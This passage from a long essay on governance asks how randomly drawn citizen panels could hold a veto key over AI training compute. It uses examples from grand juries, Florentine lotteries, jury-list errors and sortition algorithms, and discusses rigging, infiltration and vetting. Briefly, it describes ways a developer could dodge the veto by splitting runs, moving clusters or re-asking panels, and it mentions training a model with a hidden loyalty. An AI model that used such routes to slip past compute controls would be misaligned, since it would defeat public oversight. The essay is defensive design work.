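The refusals continued into the autumn. On 27 October, grand jurors refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide who had testified to Congress about Donald Trump's conduct on the day of the Capitol riot. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) attributes the run of refusals to politically motivated cases with too little evidence. Three days later, a Washington grand jury refused to indict a person accused of voting in two places, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects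 another indictment* (2026).

This is the most encouraging evidence for a lay key. Grand juries, whose members are chosen at random, had approved almost everything for decades, yet they turned down the government in cases where only its lawyers had addressed them. But grand juries also approved some of the contested cases. One indicted Letitia James the first time prosecutors sought charges, and another approved two of three counts against James Comey, a former director of the FBI.

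Politics may also explain some of the refusals. Many came from Washington, where few people vote Republican, and jurors there may have been rejecting the administration as much as its evidence. In Reid's case, a magistrate judge had found probable cause, the same standard the grand jurors were supposed to apply. A trial jury later acquitted Reid in under two hours, but it applied a stricter standard and came from the same city.

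Many grand jurors would also have known from the news who James was and that the president wanted his opponents prosecuted. Keyholders asked to approve training a model with a hidden loyalty might have no similar warning.

### Asking again

A grand jury's refusal need not end a case. Prosecutors refiled Reid's charge as a misdemeanour, which does not need a grand jury. They did the same with Sean Dunn, who had allegedly thrown a sandwich at a federal officer. Trial juries acquitted them both. When a federal grand jury refused to indict a man on a gun charge, prosecutors got the indictment from a local grand jury. A magistrate judge would not accept the indictment, but the chief judge allowed the practice because of Washington's special legal status. An AI developer could similarly get around a veto by splitting a large run into pieces too small to need a lay signature, or by moving to a cluster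 with different keyholders.

Prosecutors could also try again with new jurors. *The Grand Jury Strikes Back* (Zelinsky and Reiser, 2025) cites reports that a senior Justice Department official told prosecutors to do this. Department policy requires the responsible US attorney to approve a second attempt, which is little protection if the US attorney wants the indictment. The paper argues that the right to independent review by citizens means nothing if the government can keep trying new panels until one agrees to indict.

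A veto weakens quickly if the same request can be put to several panels. Suppose 40 per cent of the public would sign a particular permit, and a panel of 25 needs 13 votes to approve it. If members decide independently, a single panel has about a 15 per cent chance of approving. The chance that at least one of m panels approves is 1 − (1 − p)^m, where p is the chance that a single panel approves. That is about 39 per cent for three panels and about 81 per cent for ten, even though most people would refuse. Repetition works best on requests that divide people. If only one person in ten would sign, ten panels would almost certainly all refuse.

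A new panel also lets the presenter try different tactics. In Chicago, a grand jury refused to indict six people who had protested outside an immigration facility. A second attempt was cut short. On the third, the prosecutor vouched for the case, excused a grand juror who disagreed, communicated with jurors outside the grand jury room, and obtained an indictment. The government dropped the last of the charges in May 2026, after a judge ordered unredacted transcripts.

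A lay key therefore needs a rule against repeat requests. The chips cannot enforce this rule alone, because changing even a comma gives a request a new hash. A total ban on reapplying would be unfair to a developer who had fixed the problem. Somebody independent of the developer would have to decide whether the new request was different enough from the refused one, and the panel reviewing it should know about the earlier refusal.

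American courts have begun to create that kind of record. The national association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL) complains in its *Case Tracker* that refusals are reported inconsistently. Federal courts in Washington and northern Illinois now require prosecutors to notify a judge of every refusal, and in September 2026 the watchdog group CREW proposed a similar amendment to the federal rules.

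### A veto chamber on a blockchain

Optimism, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, gives some of its users a veto over changes to its software, which makes it a useful comparison for a key that controls the chips' rules. Its governance has two chambers. Voting power in the Token House depends on holdings of the project's token, while each member of the Citizens' House has one vote. Optimism's *Citizens House* lists counteracting capture of the Token House as one of the second chamber's original aims.

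The Optimism Foundation picked the house's first 24 members rather than drawing them by lottery. They invited others, and the house grew to 71 members and then 146. Optimism says that ordinary users can now register if their accounts show sustained activity, and that the Foundation may suspend anyone it suspects of running several accounts. The Foundation also proposes upgrades, such as the one in its *Governor Upgrade Proposal*, so it has some control over who can veto its own plans.

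Under the rules in *Voting Cycle Roundup #23b*, from June 2024, citizens had a week to veto any upgrade that the Token House had approved. More recently, a board of developers has approved upgrades first, and members of both houses vote only if they want to block one. Optimism records that an upgrade called U19 passed this way. A veto would only send the proposal to an appeals process. There seems to be no public report of the citizens stopping an upgrade, which may be because the upgrades were all sound or because few people examine a technical proposal in a week.

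Silence counts as consent under this system, whereas a cryptographic lock stays closed unless enough keyholders sign. A citizen panel should keep the lock's default. If the panel's signature were issued automatically unless enough members objected, an attacker could file a request during the holidays, when too few members might respond to block it.

### What each veto implies for a compute key

| Body | Who frames the question | Is refusal final? | Can the losing side ask another panel? | What blocking costs the body |
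|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman tribune | The tribune, who decides when to step in | Yes, while the tribune holds office | Only once new tribunes take over | Powerful enemies |
| People's Tribunate (proposed) | The tribunes, who choose which act to veto | No, a vetoed bill can return after a year | Yes, next year's tribunes | One of the year's three vetoes |
| Grand jury | The prosecutor | No | Yes, within a week in James's case | Very little |
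| Citizens' House | Whoever drafts the upgrade, then the developer board | No | No second panel, but an appeals process | Very little |

Whoever frames the question can strongly influence the answer. In May 2026 three judges in Wyoming dismissed nine indictments because the US attorney had called the defendants "murderers" in front of the grand jurors and said that indicting them would not take long. A developer applying for a permit would have similar opportunities to sway keyholders. Keyholders should therefore hear from someone else as well, and an outsider should be able to check a full record of the briefings. Letting a panel choose its own question, as the tribunes did, would also be risky, since its members could refuse a safe run simply because they disliked AI.

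When a refusal is final, the people who can refuse come under pressure, as Octavius did. Letting the developer appeal moves that pressure to whoever hears the appeal, although even a short delay may give other people a chance to notice a plot. A government can also abolish the veto, as some have done by abolishing trial juries.

Grand jurors lose very little by blocking an indictment unless someone threatens them, yet they rarely do it. This somewhat eases the worry that citizens who could veto without penalty would refuse constantly, and it suggests that the earlier guess of one wrongful refusal in ten may be too high. But a panel that heard from a developer's critics would probably refuse more often than a grand jury, which hears only prosecutors.

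*Why don't philosophers propose institutional reforms* suggests replacing McCormick's veto with a power to call a referendum on repealing a law. If three of these referendums failed, all the tribunes would lose their posts and a lottery would choose new ones. A compute panel could be replaced in the same way after a review body overturned three of its refusals. This would discourage careless refusals, but members with two already overturned might sign something they distrusted to keep their posts. An attacker who controlled the review body could also remove a stubborn panel by overturning three of its refusals.

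## Who runs the lottery?

When a panel's term ends, somebody has to organise the draw for the next one. That means obtaining a list of citizens, inviting them, deciding which groups need seats, generating random numbers, and ruling on excuses and replacements. Anyone who controls one of these jobs may be able to choose the keyholders while the lottery appears normal, and would then not need to bribe them.

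### The purses of Florence

From 1328 the Republic of Florence filled its highest executive offices by lot. Brown University Library's *Brief Historical Overview* describes the procedure. A commission first voted on which guild members were fit for office. Officials put the approved names into purses and kept them in a chest, under lock and key, in the sacristy of Santa Croce. When offices fell vacant, they took the chest to the government palace, where a notary drew names in front of the serving officials. If the person drawn was dead, too young, behind on taxes or too recently in office, the notary drew another name.

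For decades the draw itself seems to have been fair. Belloc, Drago and colleagues (2022), in *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture*, analysed 34,546 draws from 1393 to 1479. Until 1426, political allegiance had little to do with how often a family's names came up. Cosimo de' Medici, a banker who had become the republic's largest lender, took control of the city in 1434. From 1457 to 1479, some families' names came up significantly less often than others', and all of those families whose allegiance is known had opposed the Medici.

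The Medici left the formal institutions unchanged but relied on officials called *accoppiatori* to preselect the candidates for the draw. Earlier rulers had created a special purse, the *borsellino*, for the names of guildsmen they thought loyal, and used it to fill half the major guilds' seats on the city's governing board.

None of this was visible in the turnover of office-holders. Office was no more concentrated than before, and 145 families that had held no seats between 1393 and 1426 held about a fifth of the seats over the next thirty years. Many of the newcomers were rich taxpayers whose support the Medici wanted. If a citizen panel were full of new members, that would be equally weak evidence that nobody had picked them.

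### A city coded as dead

A list can also go badly wrong by accident. The federal court in Hartford, Connecticut, chose jurors from a master list of about 68,000 names, meant to contain a tenth of the registered voters in each of 84 towns and cities. By 1992 its staff had posted 4,631 questionnaires, none of them to residents of Hartford or New Britain, the area's two largest cities. About 63 per cent of the area's Black adults and 68 per cent of its Hispanic adults lived in those two cities. *U.S. v. Jackman* (1995), a Second Circuit appeal ruling, attributes Hartford's omission to a programming error that had turned the "d" in the city's name into a code for "deceased". Nobody explained why New Britain's names had not reached the computer.

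Counting the invitations sent to each town would have exposed the problem. Even if the two cities had held only 1 per cent of the names, the chance of 4,631 random letters all missing them would have been 0.99^4,631, which is less than one in a hundred billion billion. If the operator of a keyholder lottery published these counts, any outsider could run the same check. It would also reveal deliberate omissions, which a saboteur could otherwise pass off as a bug.

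The court's staff then compiled a corrected list that included both cities, but the jury clerk kept using her old pool and turned to the new list only when she ran short. For Gary Jackman's bank robbery trial in 1993, she took 78 of the 100 names from the old pool. The people who turned up for jury selection included one Hispanic citizen and no Black citizens, and the appeal court reversed Jackman's conviction. The Appeal's *Eradicating bias from jury selection is only half the battle* describes a similar failure in Kent County, Michigan, where hundreds of thousands of people, many of them Black, received no jury summons.

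### Invitations and quotas

Citizens' assemblies rarely compel anyone to serve. Their organisers invite a large random sample and choose members from the volunteers, who tend to differ from the rest of the population. Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* gives figures for Climate Assembly UK, which the House of Commons commissioned in 2019. The organisers wrote to 30,000 households, got 1,727 volunteers and chose 110. Among the volunteers, 63 per cent had the highest level of education, compared with 27 per cent of the population.

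The people who recruit members need supervision. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly hired a polling company, Red C, to recruit its members. In February 2018 the assembly disclosed that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts. The seven had attended one weekend meeting, on how Ireland holds referendums, months after the assembly finished its work on abortion. The recruiter seems to have been taking a shortcut rather than trying to rig the assembly, but someone trying to rig a selection could use the same method. Posting numbered invitations from a central office and phoning some recruits to ask how they heard about the job would each make this harder.

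Organisers correct the imbalance among volunteers with quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group. Climate Assembly UK had quotas for seven characteristics, including people's views on climate change. A compute panel might reasonably have one for attitudes to AI, but whoever wrote the survey question measuring those attitudes could bias the panel's makeup before the draw.

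Quotas can even guarantee some volunteers a seat. Suppose three graduates and one non-graduate volunteer for a two-person panel that must have one of each. The non-graduate sits on all three valid panels. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) compared four selection methods on 47 real assemblies. With each method, at least half of the assemblies had a volunteer who was practically certain of a seat.

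An organiser who had seen the pool could therefore write a quota that only a friend could fill. Publishing the quotas before anyone volunteers would prevent this, though the organiser may later find that no panel can meet them all. The Center for Climate Assemblies handled that problem in one selection by ranking its targets, so that the least important could be relaxed first. The organiser of a keyholder lottery should also publish such a ranking in advance.

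### How an algorithm shares out the chances

Many panels can usually satisfy the quotas, so there has to be a way to choose one. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes a sortition algorithm as assigning a probability to each valid panel, after which the operator draws one panel using those probabilities. A volunteer's chance of serving is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include them. Across all volunteers, these chances add up to the number of seats, so raising one person's chance lowers somebody else's.

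Older software did not calculate these chances. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used a program that added volunteers one at a time, picking at random from whichever group seemed most urgently short of members. If the program could not complete a valid panel, it started again. It usually found one eventually, but it gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected.

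Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, introduced a replacement called LEXIMIN. It makes the lowest chance of selection in the pool as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. There are far more ways to choose 110 people from 1,727 than there are atoms in the observable universe, so LEXIMIN starts with a few valid panels and finds the fairest probabilities for choosing among them. It then adds the valid panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats until no other panel would help.

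Flanigan and colleagues tested both methods on data from ten assemblies. The table shows four of them.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, old method | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation (Climate Assembly UK) | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
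| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten assemblies, the old method gave at least one volunteer a close to zero chance of being selected. These volunteers tended to have several characteristics that were overrepresented in the pool. Under LEXIMIN, the volunteer least likely to be selected had between 26 and 65 per cent of the average chance.

A lottery can give each individual a fair chance and still be vulnerable to a plot. LEXIMIN makes its final draw from only a small number of panels, which de Azevedo and Gölz point out can closely link some volunteers' chances of being selected. Many different sets of panels produce the same individual chances, so details of the software determine which set the operator gets.

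A dishonest operator could rig the lottery without giving any ally a better-than-average chance of serving. Suppose 250 people volunteer for a panel of 25 that needs 13 votes to sign, and the operator lists 1,000 possible panels, one of which is drawn at random. If the operator puts the same 13 allies together on 100 of the panels and leaves them off the rest, each ally has a 10 per cent chance of serving, which is the average for the pool, but the allies also have a 10 per cent chance of controlling the key. If every group of 25 volunteers were equally likely, the chance of those 13 all serving together would be less than one in a hundred trillion. Auditors who checked only each person's chance of serving would miss this, so they also need to check who appears with whom.

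De Azevedo and Gölz's algorithm, MAXENTROPY, gives every valid panel the same probability. Repeatedly drawing 25 names at random until a group meets the quotas would give the same result, but MAXENTROPY is much faster because it uses an efficient method of counting panels. Once the quotas and the pool are settled, the operator has no discretion, and the outcome is as hard to predict as the quotas permit.

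MAXENTROPY worked on 78 of 86 real selections and failed on some with unusually many quotas. It is also less fair to individuals than LEXIMIN. In the 47 assemblies that de Azevedo and Gölz compared, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4 per cent under MAXENTROPY and 8 per cent under LEXIMIN. A combined version aims for LEXIMIN's individual chances while spreading the draw over as many panels as possible, but it handled only 48 of the 86 selections within the time limit. Plain MAXENTROPY seems the better choice for a compute key, because a plotter who can arrange the panels is a bigger danger than somewhat unequal chances.

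### Where the random numbers come from

Even a perfect set of panels is useless if someone can predict which one the lottery will pick. Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran Hot Lotto and other American lottery games. He planted code in its random number generators that made the winning numbers predictable on a few dates each year. In December 2010 he bought the winning ticket in Iowa for a Hot Lotto jackpot advertised at $16.5 million. Investigators became suspicious when the people claiming the prize would not say who had bought the ticket, and Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017.

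If people who distrust each other run the lottery together, no single insider can rig it. The mathematician Matthew Gray describes one method in *Large Scale Secure Sortition Part 1*. To choose one of 1,000 panels, each contributor secretly writes down a number from 0 to 999. Everyone reveals their number at the same moment, and the sum is divided by 1,000. The remainder determines the panel. If the other numbers leave a remainder of 412, adding an honest contributor's random number still makes all 1,000 panels equally likely. One honest contributor is therefore enough to keep the draw fair, even if all the others are conspiring.

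One reader doubted that anybody needed this, having heard no complaints of rigging from people who buy lottery tickets every week. But the people who played the lotteries Tipton rigged hadn't noticed either, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that a lottery is fair. Another reader thought an agency like the CIA could easily tamper with stock-market figures, which some digital lotteries use for randomness. Such tampering would matter here because the lock is designed partly to restrain governments.

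The method fails if one contributor can see the other numbers before choosing. Gray's favourite solution is a public ceremony in which everyone burns the envelopes around flame-proof cards. Contributors in different places can instead publish a hash of their number first and reveal the number later. They should add a long random string to the number before hashing, because otherwise an attacker could hash all 1,000 possible numbers and find the match.

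The last person to reveal still has an advantage. An attacker in that position can calculate the result and, if they dislike it, claim to have lost their number. If the rules then require a new draw, an attacker who would welcome 10 per cent of the possible panels has a 19 per cent chance of getting one. Contributors can guard against this by giving encrypted pieces of their numbers to the others beforehand, so that a majority can reconstruct any missing number. But a majority could also conspire to learn the numbers early. Gray notes that, according to a result by Cleve, every scheme of this kind involves some compromise.

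### A draw that outsiders can check

A verifiable draw for a citizen panel could go like this:

1. Before inviting anyone, the operator publishes the quotas, the order in which they may give way, the grounds for excusing people and the exact version of the selection software.
2. When volunteering closes, the operator gives each volunteer a number and publishes a hash of the complete list, which would expose any later change. Each volunteer gets a receipt that proves their entry is included.
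3. The operator runs the software and publishes 1,000 valid panels, numbered 000 to 999, showing volunteers only by their numbers.
4. Several rival organisations publish hashes of their secret numbers and then reveal them. The remainder from their sum picks the panel.
5. Anyone can check the hashes, repeat the sum and look up the winning panel.

The operator must publish the panels before it knows the random number, or it could move a friendly panel to the winning position. MAXENTROPY also needs random numbers to produce the 1,000 panels in the third step. These should come from the same rivals in an earlier round, because otherwise the operator could rerun the software until it got a list it liked.

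Organisers have already done much of this in public. Flanigan and colleagues helped to select a panel in Michigan from 1,000 possible panels, using lottery machines to draw its three-digit number live. Volunteers could see on a screen how many of the panels each of them was on.

A list of 1,000 panels only approximates MAXENTROPY's intended chances. De Azevedo and Gölz calculate that, with 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 listed panels, there is at least a 99 per cent probability that nobody's chance is off by more than 2.5 percentage points. For a panel of 25, that limit is as large as the average chance of selection, 2.5 per cent. The typical error would be far smaller, but a longer list would be safer.

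Privacy limits what the public can check. Flanigan and colleagues did not publish their data on volunteers, because age, region, education and other details can together identify a person. The public could repeat the final draw, but a smaller group of auditors would probably have to confirm that the panels met the quotas and that the software had produced them.

None of these checks would have helped the people of Hartford. An outsider repeating the court's draw would have got the same jurors and confirmed that the computer had chosen correctly from its list, even though the list omitted the city. The published hash proves only that nobody changed the list after the operator committed to it.

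### Excusing and replacing members

After the draw, some members will fall ill, move away or change their minds. In Florence, only about 30 per cent of the recorded draws led to a term in office, so officials who could disqualify people had many chances to do so. Belloc and colleagues attribute a rise in disqualifications for unpaid tax mainly to a new wealth register, but cannot rule out that some were political. Hartford's jury clerk also removed people by hand, including those who were travelling or pregnant.

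A few biased decisions can change a panel's vote. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of the public would sign a permit, and a random panel of 25 has about a 15 per cent chance of approving it. If an official identifies five members who would refuse, excuses them and draws replacements at random, the chance of approval rises to about 42 per cent. If the official instead handpicks five replacements who would sign, it rises to about 85 per cent. A security service that rejects members after a background check could have the same effect.

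The operator can draw substitutes along with the panel, in a fixed order, so that no one chooses the replacements later. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose substitutes who keep a panel balanced when people leave, and *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes a way to select panels that remain representative after some members drop out. Neither approach stops an official from inventing reasons to excuse someone. To prevent that, the operator would have to publish every excusal with its reason, and the excluded person would need a right of appeal.

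### Choosing an operator

Courts have long experience of summoning citizens, and they can make officials explain their actions. Jackman won his appeal partly because the jury clerk had to testify about how she built her lists. But the court had mailed thousands of questionnaires without noticing that its two largest cities were missing from those lists. It may be wiser to have a court hear complaints about a lottery than run it.

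An electoral commission usually has access to the voter register and is used to working in front of observers from rival parties, but governments often appoint its members. A president who planned to use AI to stay in power would already want to control the commission to win the next election, and that control would extend to the keyholder lottery.

A specialist contractor would know the software well. The Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels by June 2021. But contractors want to please whoever awards the next contract, and the Irish case shows how much can depend on one recruiter.

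Rival bodies could run the lottery together, although sharing the draw is easier than sharing decisions about who may be excused from the panel. As long as everyone reveals their random numbers at once, each new contributor can only make the draw safer, so an opposition party, a competing AI company and a foreign university could all take part. If every rival had to agree to an excusal, they might keep a seriously ill member on the panel, while a simple majority might remove members it disliked.

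It therefore seems best to split the work. The electoral commission could compile the list, a contractor could run the published software, rival organisations could supply the random numbers, and a court could decide disputed excusals. All of them would still depend on the voter register. Connecticut's federal court began combining voter lists with driving licence records after the failure in Hartford. A keyholder lottery should also use at least two independent databases, so that an error or forgery in one cannot remove a whole city from the draw.

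## Who accepts the role, and can organised groups get their people in?

Even a fair draw from a complete list only decides who is invited, and most people invited to a citizens' assembly never reply. A political movement can take advantage of this without tampering with the lottery if its members accept whenever they are invited.

### How many people say yes

Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* reports a 5.8 per cent response to its 30,000 letters, within the usual British range of 3 to 7 per cent. Of the 110 people selected, 108 came to the first weekend, and attendance never fell below 103.

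Germany's parliament got a better response in 2023, when it set up an assembly on food policy. It wrote to 19,327 people, and 2,220 of them (11.5 per cent) volunteered. But *Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“* (Sack, Freier and colleagues, 2024) reports that 39 of the 160 people drawn withdrew before the first meeting. To replace them, the organisers approached 70 people on the waiting list and recruited 36, so the assembly started with 157 members. Only 111 attended the whole of the third and last weekend in Berlin, partly because of a rail strike.

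Japan makes service compulsory, at least on paper. Its lay judges are citizens who sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide the sentence. The courts draw candidates by lot and can fine those who stay away without good reason up to ¥100,000. The idea was unpopular from the start. In a newspaper poll in April 2009, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *In Japan, many now hope to dodge jury duty*, 79.2 per cent of respondents said they did not want to serve.

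The share of lay judge candidates in Japan who declined rose from 53.1 per cent in 2009 to 67.0 per cent in 2018, according to Death Penalty News (2019). It was 67.6 per cent in 2024, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *令和６年における裁判員裁判の実施状況等に関する資料* (2025). No-shows also increased. In the first five months of trials, just under 11 per cent of those summoned failed to appear, according to a tally in The Japan Times (2010). In 2024, about a third of the candidates whom the courts still expected did not come. Of the 102,787 people drawn that year, 23,317 (about 23 per cent) came to court.

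Many of those who declined were old or ill rather than unwilling. The Courts of Japan's *調査票回答結果*, a summary of replies from people listed for 2025, shows that about a quarter of the 198,500 claimed a standard ground for being excused. Nearly three-quarters of these were 70 or older, and most of the others were seriously ill or injured. Work matters more when a trial is long. The Japan Times (2018) describes a murder case in Himeji with more than 70 hearings, in which 420 of the 501 candidates declined, citing their jobs.

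Japan's courts seem to have fined nobody for not serving in 2009, since they could easily find replacements. The Supreme Court said in 2019 that refusals were not affecting the system's operation. Courts can fill their seats by replacing people who refuse, but those who serve may not be representative of the public.

### Traits that quotas miss

Quotas worked well for some of the traits that the German organisers measured. People with little formal education are usually scarce in such assemblies, but here they held 23 per cent of the places, the same as their share of the population. Graduates got too few places, possibly because less educated people often replaced those who withdrew.

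The organisers had no quota for migration background. About 10 per cent of the members who answered a survey were immigrants or had an immigrant parent, compared with about 30 per cent of the population. There were differences in attitude as well:

| Attitude | Assembly members surveyed | Population surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust other people | 39% | 18% |
| Tend to distrust other people | 16% | 43% |
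| Place themselves on the left | 29% | 20% |
| Place themselves on the right | 10% | 16% |

Only about 100 members answered these questions, and trusting people may also be more willing to fill in surveys. The members had already met before answering, which could have raised their trust in others. Still, the gap in trust is large, and it matters because a keyholder sometimes has to suspect the person making the request.

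People who care about a subject are also more likely to volunteer. Scientific American notes that people worried about climate change were over-represented among Climate Assembly UK's volunteers. The quota for climate views corrected this, and 49 per cent of the final members were "very concerned", compared with 52 per cent of the public. The *Evaluation of CAUK* found that members' views on climate change were broadly representative before the assembly began. But a quota for sceptics cannot ensure that the sceptics who volunteer resemble those who did not respond to the invitation.

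Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, propose a statistical correction. They combine data from a real panel with population surveys to estimate how likely each volunteer was to accept, then use these estimates to make everyone's overall chance of serving nearly equal. For example, if 10 per cent of graduates and 2 per cent of other people accept, each non-graduate volunteer needs five times a graduate volunteer's chance of selection. The estimates can only account for traits in the data, so they would miss the eagerness of a secretive movement's members if nobody had recorded who belonged to it.

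Organisers also have to decide which traits deserve a quota. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) asks people in Britain which of two imaginary candidates would represent them better. The candidates differ in age, education and other common quota traits, and also in political party and concern about climate change. A similar survey could help set quotas for a compute panel.

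### What a committed half per cent can do

A small movement can make up a large part of the pool if its members accept the role far more often than everyone else. Its share of the pool is ma / (ma + (1 − m)b), where m is its share of the population, a is the rate at which its members accept, and b is the rate at which other people accept.

A movement with 0.5 per cent of the population would have 300,000 members in a country of 60 million. If all of them accept and 3 per cent of other people do, the movement makes up 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.03), or about 14 per cent, of the pool. A random panel of twelve then includes at least one member about 84 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation with the response rates above, ignoring quotas.

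| Response rate among everyone else | Movement's share of the pool | Chance of at least one member on a panel of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 84% |
| 5.8% (UK climate assembly) | 8% | 63% |
| 11.5% (German food assembly) | 4% | 40% |
| 23% (Japanese candidates who came to court in 2024) | 2% | 23% |
| 100% (compulsory service with no refusals) | 0.5% | 6% |

No movement is this disciplined, but if only half its members accepted, the figure in the first row would still be 62 per cent. The tactic would be much harder for a company. If an AI developer had 5,000 employees in a country of 60 million and all of them accepted, the chance of one being on the panel would be about 3 per cent.

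One member's power depends on the voting rule. If all twelve members must sign, a single opponent of AI can block every permit. On a panel of 25 that needs 13 votes, the movement would have between three and four members on average, and about one chance in 100,000 of a majority.

Even a few organised members could decide close votes. If each ordinary member independently has a 60 per cent chance of signing a harmless request, a panel of 25 that needs 13 votes approves it about 85 per cent of the time. Four members who always refuse reduce that to 52 per cent. Committed members are also less likely than ordinary members to stop coming. If six of the 21 ordinary members drop out, roughly the German rate, and nobody replaces them, 13 of the remaining 15 must vote to sign, and the chance of approval falls to about 3 per cent.

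For a lock against coups, the more worrying group may be a president's most loyal supporters. If they are 10 per cent of the population and 20 per cent of them accept the role, compared with 3 per cent of everyone else, they would form about 43 per cent of the pool and have a 22 per cent chance of holding at least 13 of the 25 seats. If everyone accepted at the same rate, that chance would be about one in six million.

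### Germany's lay judges

In these examples, a movement can use only the members who happen to be invited. Germany's lay judge positions are easier to target because people can apply, so a movement can ask all its members to do so. Before the 2024–2028 term, towns asked interested residents to come forward, as the Sächsisches Staatsministerium der Justiz's *Schöffenwahl 2023* (2023) explains. Towns then drew up lists of candidates, and committees at the local courts made the final choice.

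A representative of an association told Jungle World, a German weekly, that the North Saxony branch of the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) had urged people to apply to become lay judges. The representative said other parties, including the Greens in Berlin, had held information events. There seems to be no public count of how many people responded to the AfD's appeal or became lay judges.

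In January 2023, Saxony's justice minister publicly encouraged citizens in general to apply. Whether or not the minister had the far right in mind, a larger pool of applicants reduces any organised group's share of it.

AfD councillors also went to court over who sat on a selection committee. In July 2023 Leipzig's city council had filled the last place on the local court's committee with a candidate proposed by the centre-right CDU. An administrative court rejected their request in August. According to Medienservice Sachsen, it held that councillors may vote freely and that federal law requires only that committee members live in the district. A higher court upheld the decision (Sächsisches Oberverwaltungsgericht, *Wahl der Vertrauenspersonen für die Schöffenwahl durch den Leipziger Stadtrat hat Bestand*, 2023).

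This arrangement lets a council majority keep a minority party off the committee. It would offer much less protection if the party trying to place its own people held the majority. For a compute key, a lottery among invited people seems safer than having a committee choose from open applications.

### Lying about yourself

Volunteers can also improve their odds by giving false answers. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) cites anecdotes from people who run these lotteries that volunteers who lie tend to claim to belong to a marginalised group with few volunteers, especially when the claim is hard to check.

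A group can greatly increase its expected number of seats if its members lie about their qualifications. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 volunteers for a panel of 25, only 30 people have no qualifications, and five seats are reserved for them. Each of the 30 has about a 17 per cent chance of serving, while everyone else has about a 2 per cent chance. If 20 graduates from one movement hide their degrees, 50 people compete for the five reserved seats. Together, the 20 graduates can then expect two seats on average instead of 0.4, and each honest claimant's chance falls to 10 per cent.

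Selection rules differ in how much volunteers can gain by lying. De Azevedo and Gölz cite a proof that under LEXIMIN, the algorithm that raises the lowest chances first, liars can increase their chance of selection by almost 100 percentage points as the pool grows. A rule that keeps every volunteer's chance as close as possible to the average is the hardest to manipulate, but it usually leaves many people with no chance. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* proposes a compromise called Goldilocks, which avoids very high and very low chances.

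But no algorithm can detect false answers. In the example, five seats go to people who claim to have no qualifications, whichever rule the operator uses. Organisers can check age and address against official records and could ask a university about a degree, but they cannot check what someone thinks about AI or, where ballots are secret, how they voted. This is a problem because volunteers may differ most from the public in their attitudes. A quota for attitudes to AI would correct for self-selection among honest volunteers, but it would also let a disciplined movement spread its members across the categories. Such a quota may still be worthwhile, though it should not be the main defence against infiltration.

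### Compulsory service

Compulsory service would do more to stop infiltration than any change to the algorithm, and it would also bring in people who distrust officials or have no interest in AI. The Japanese row in the table suggests that a duty to serve helps a good deal even when some people avoid it.

Pay, expenses and job protection could reduce much of the practical burden. Climate Assembly UK paid members £150 a weekend and covered their travel and childcare. In the German survey, 15 members said their employers had given them paid leave, while 18 had only unpaid leave, 22 had used holiday and 11 had lost income. A keyholder should receive at least their normal earnings and have a legal right to return to their job. Otherwise, hardship excusals would remove the self-employed and people with insecure work, leaving a panel of those who could afford to serve. Illness and caring duties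 would still justify an excusal, preferably on grounds written into law.

The danger is harder to deal with. A keyholder might have to keep secrets from their family and could become a target for people trying to take over a country. Unlike someone who volunteers after hearing this, a conscript has not accepted the risk, and one who badly wants to be left alone might sign whatever would end the pressure. Some people also dread the responsibility. One woman told the South China Morning Post that she had not wanted to become a lay judge because she would have been responsible for what happened to the defendant.

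States compel people to take risks, especially in wartime, and defenders of compulsory keyholding could argue that stopping a coup is just as important. That argument is weaker here because plenty of people would volunteer, and the state would be conscripting others only because it did not trust the mix of volunteers. Excusing everyone who was afraid would be kinder, but the panel would then effectively be made up of volunteers.

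A better compromise might be to make only the first meeting compulsory. Everyone drawn would attend a paid briefing on the work and its dangers, and could then decline without giving a reason. This would reach people who would have ignored a letter but might agree once they understood the job. If 30 per cent of those drawn accepted, the half-per-cent movement's chance of getting someone onto a panel of twelve would fall from 84 to 18 per cent. But if the briefing put off all but 3 per cent, the chance would still be 84 per cent. A trial of the briefing could show how many people accept before anyone has to hold a real key.

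## Can randomly chosen people be vetted for secret work?

A lottery that draws from the whole population will sometimes pick someone who shouldn't be trusted with secrets. A state that shows secret files to keyholders will want to vet them first, a job its security agencies normally do. But lay keyholders are there partly to restrain the government those agencies serve, so letting an agency reject candidates gives the government some influence over who can refuse it.

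Keyholders would not always need to see state secrets. If a company wants to train a commercial model, most of the sensitive material will be trade secrets, and a confidentiality agreement may be enough. The difficulty starts when the customer is an army, or when the case for hurrying rests on intelligence about a rival country.

### Eight months and 13 headings

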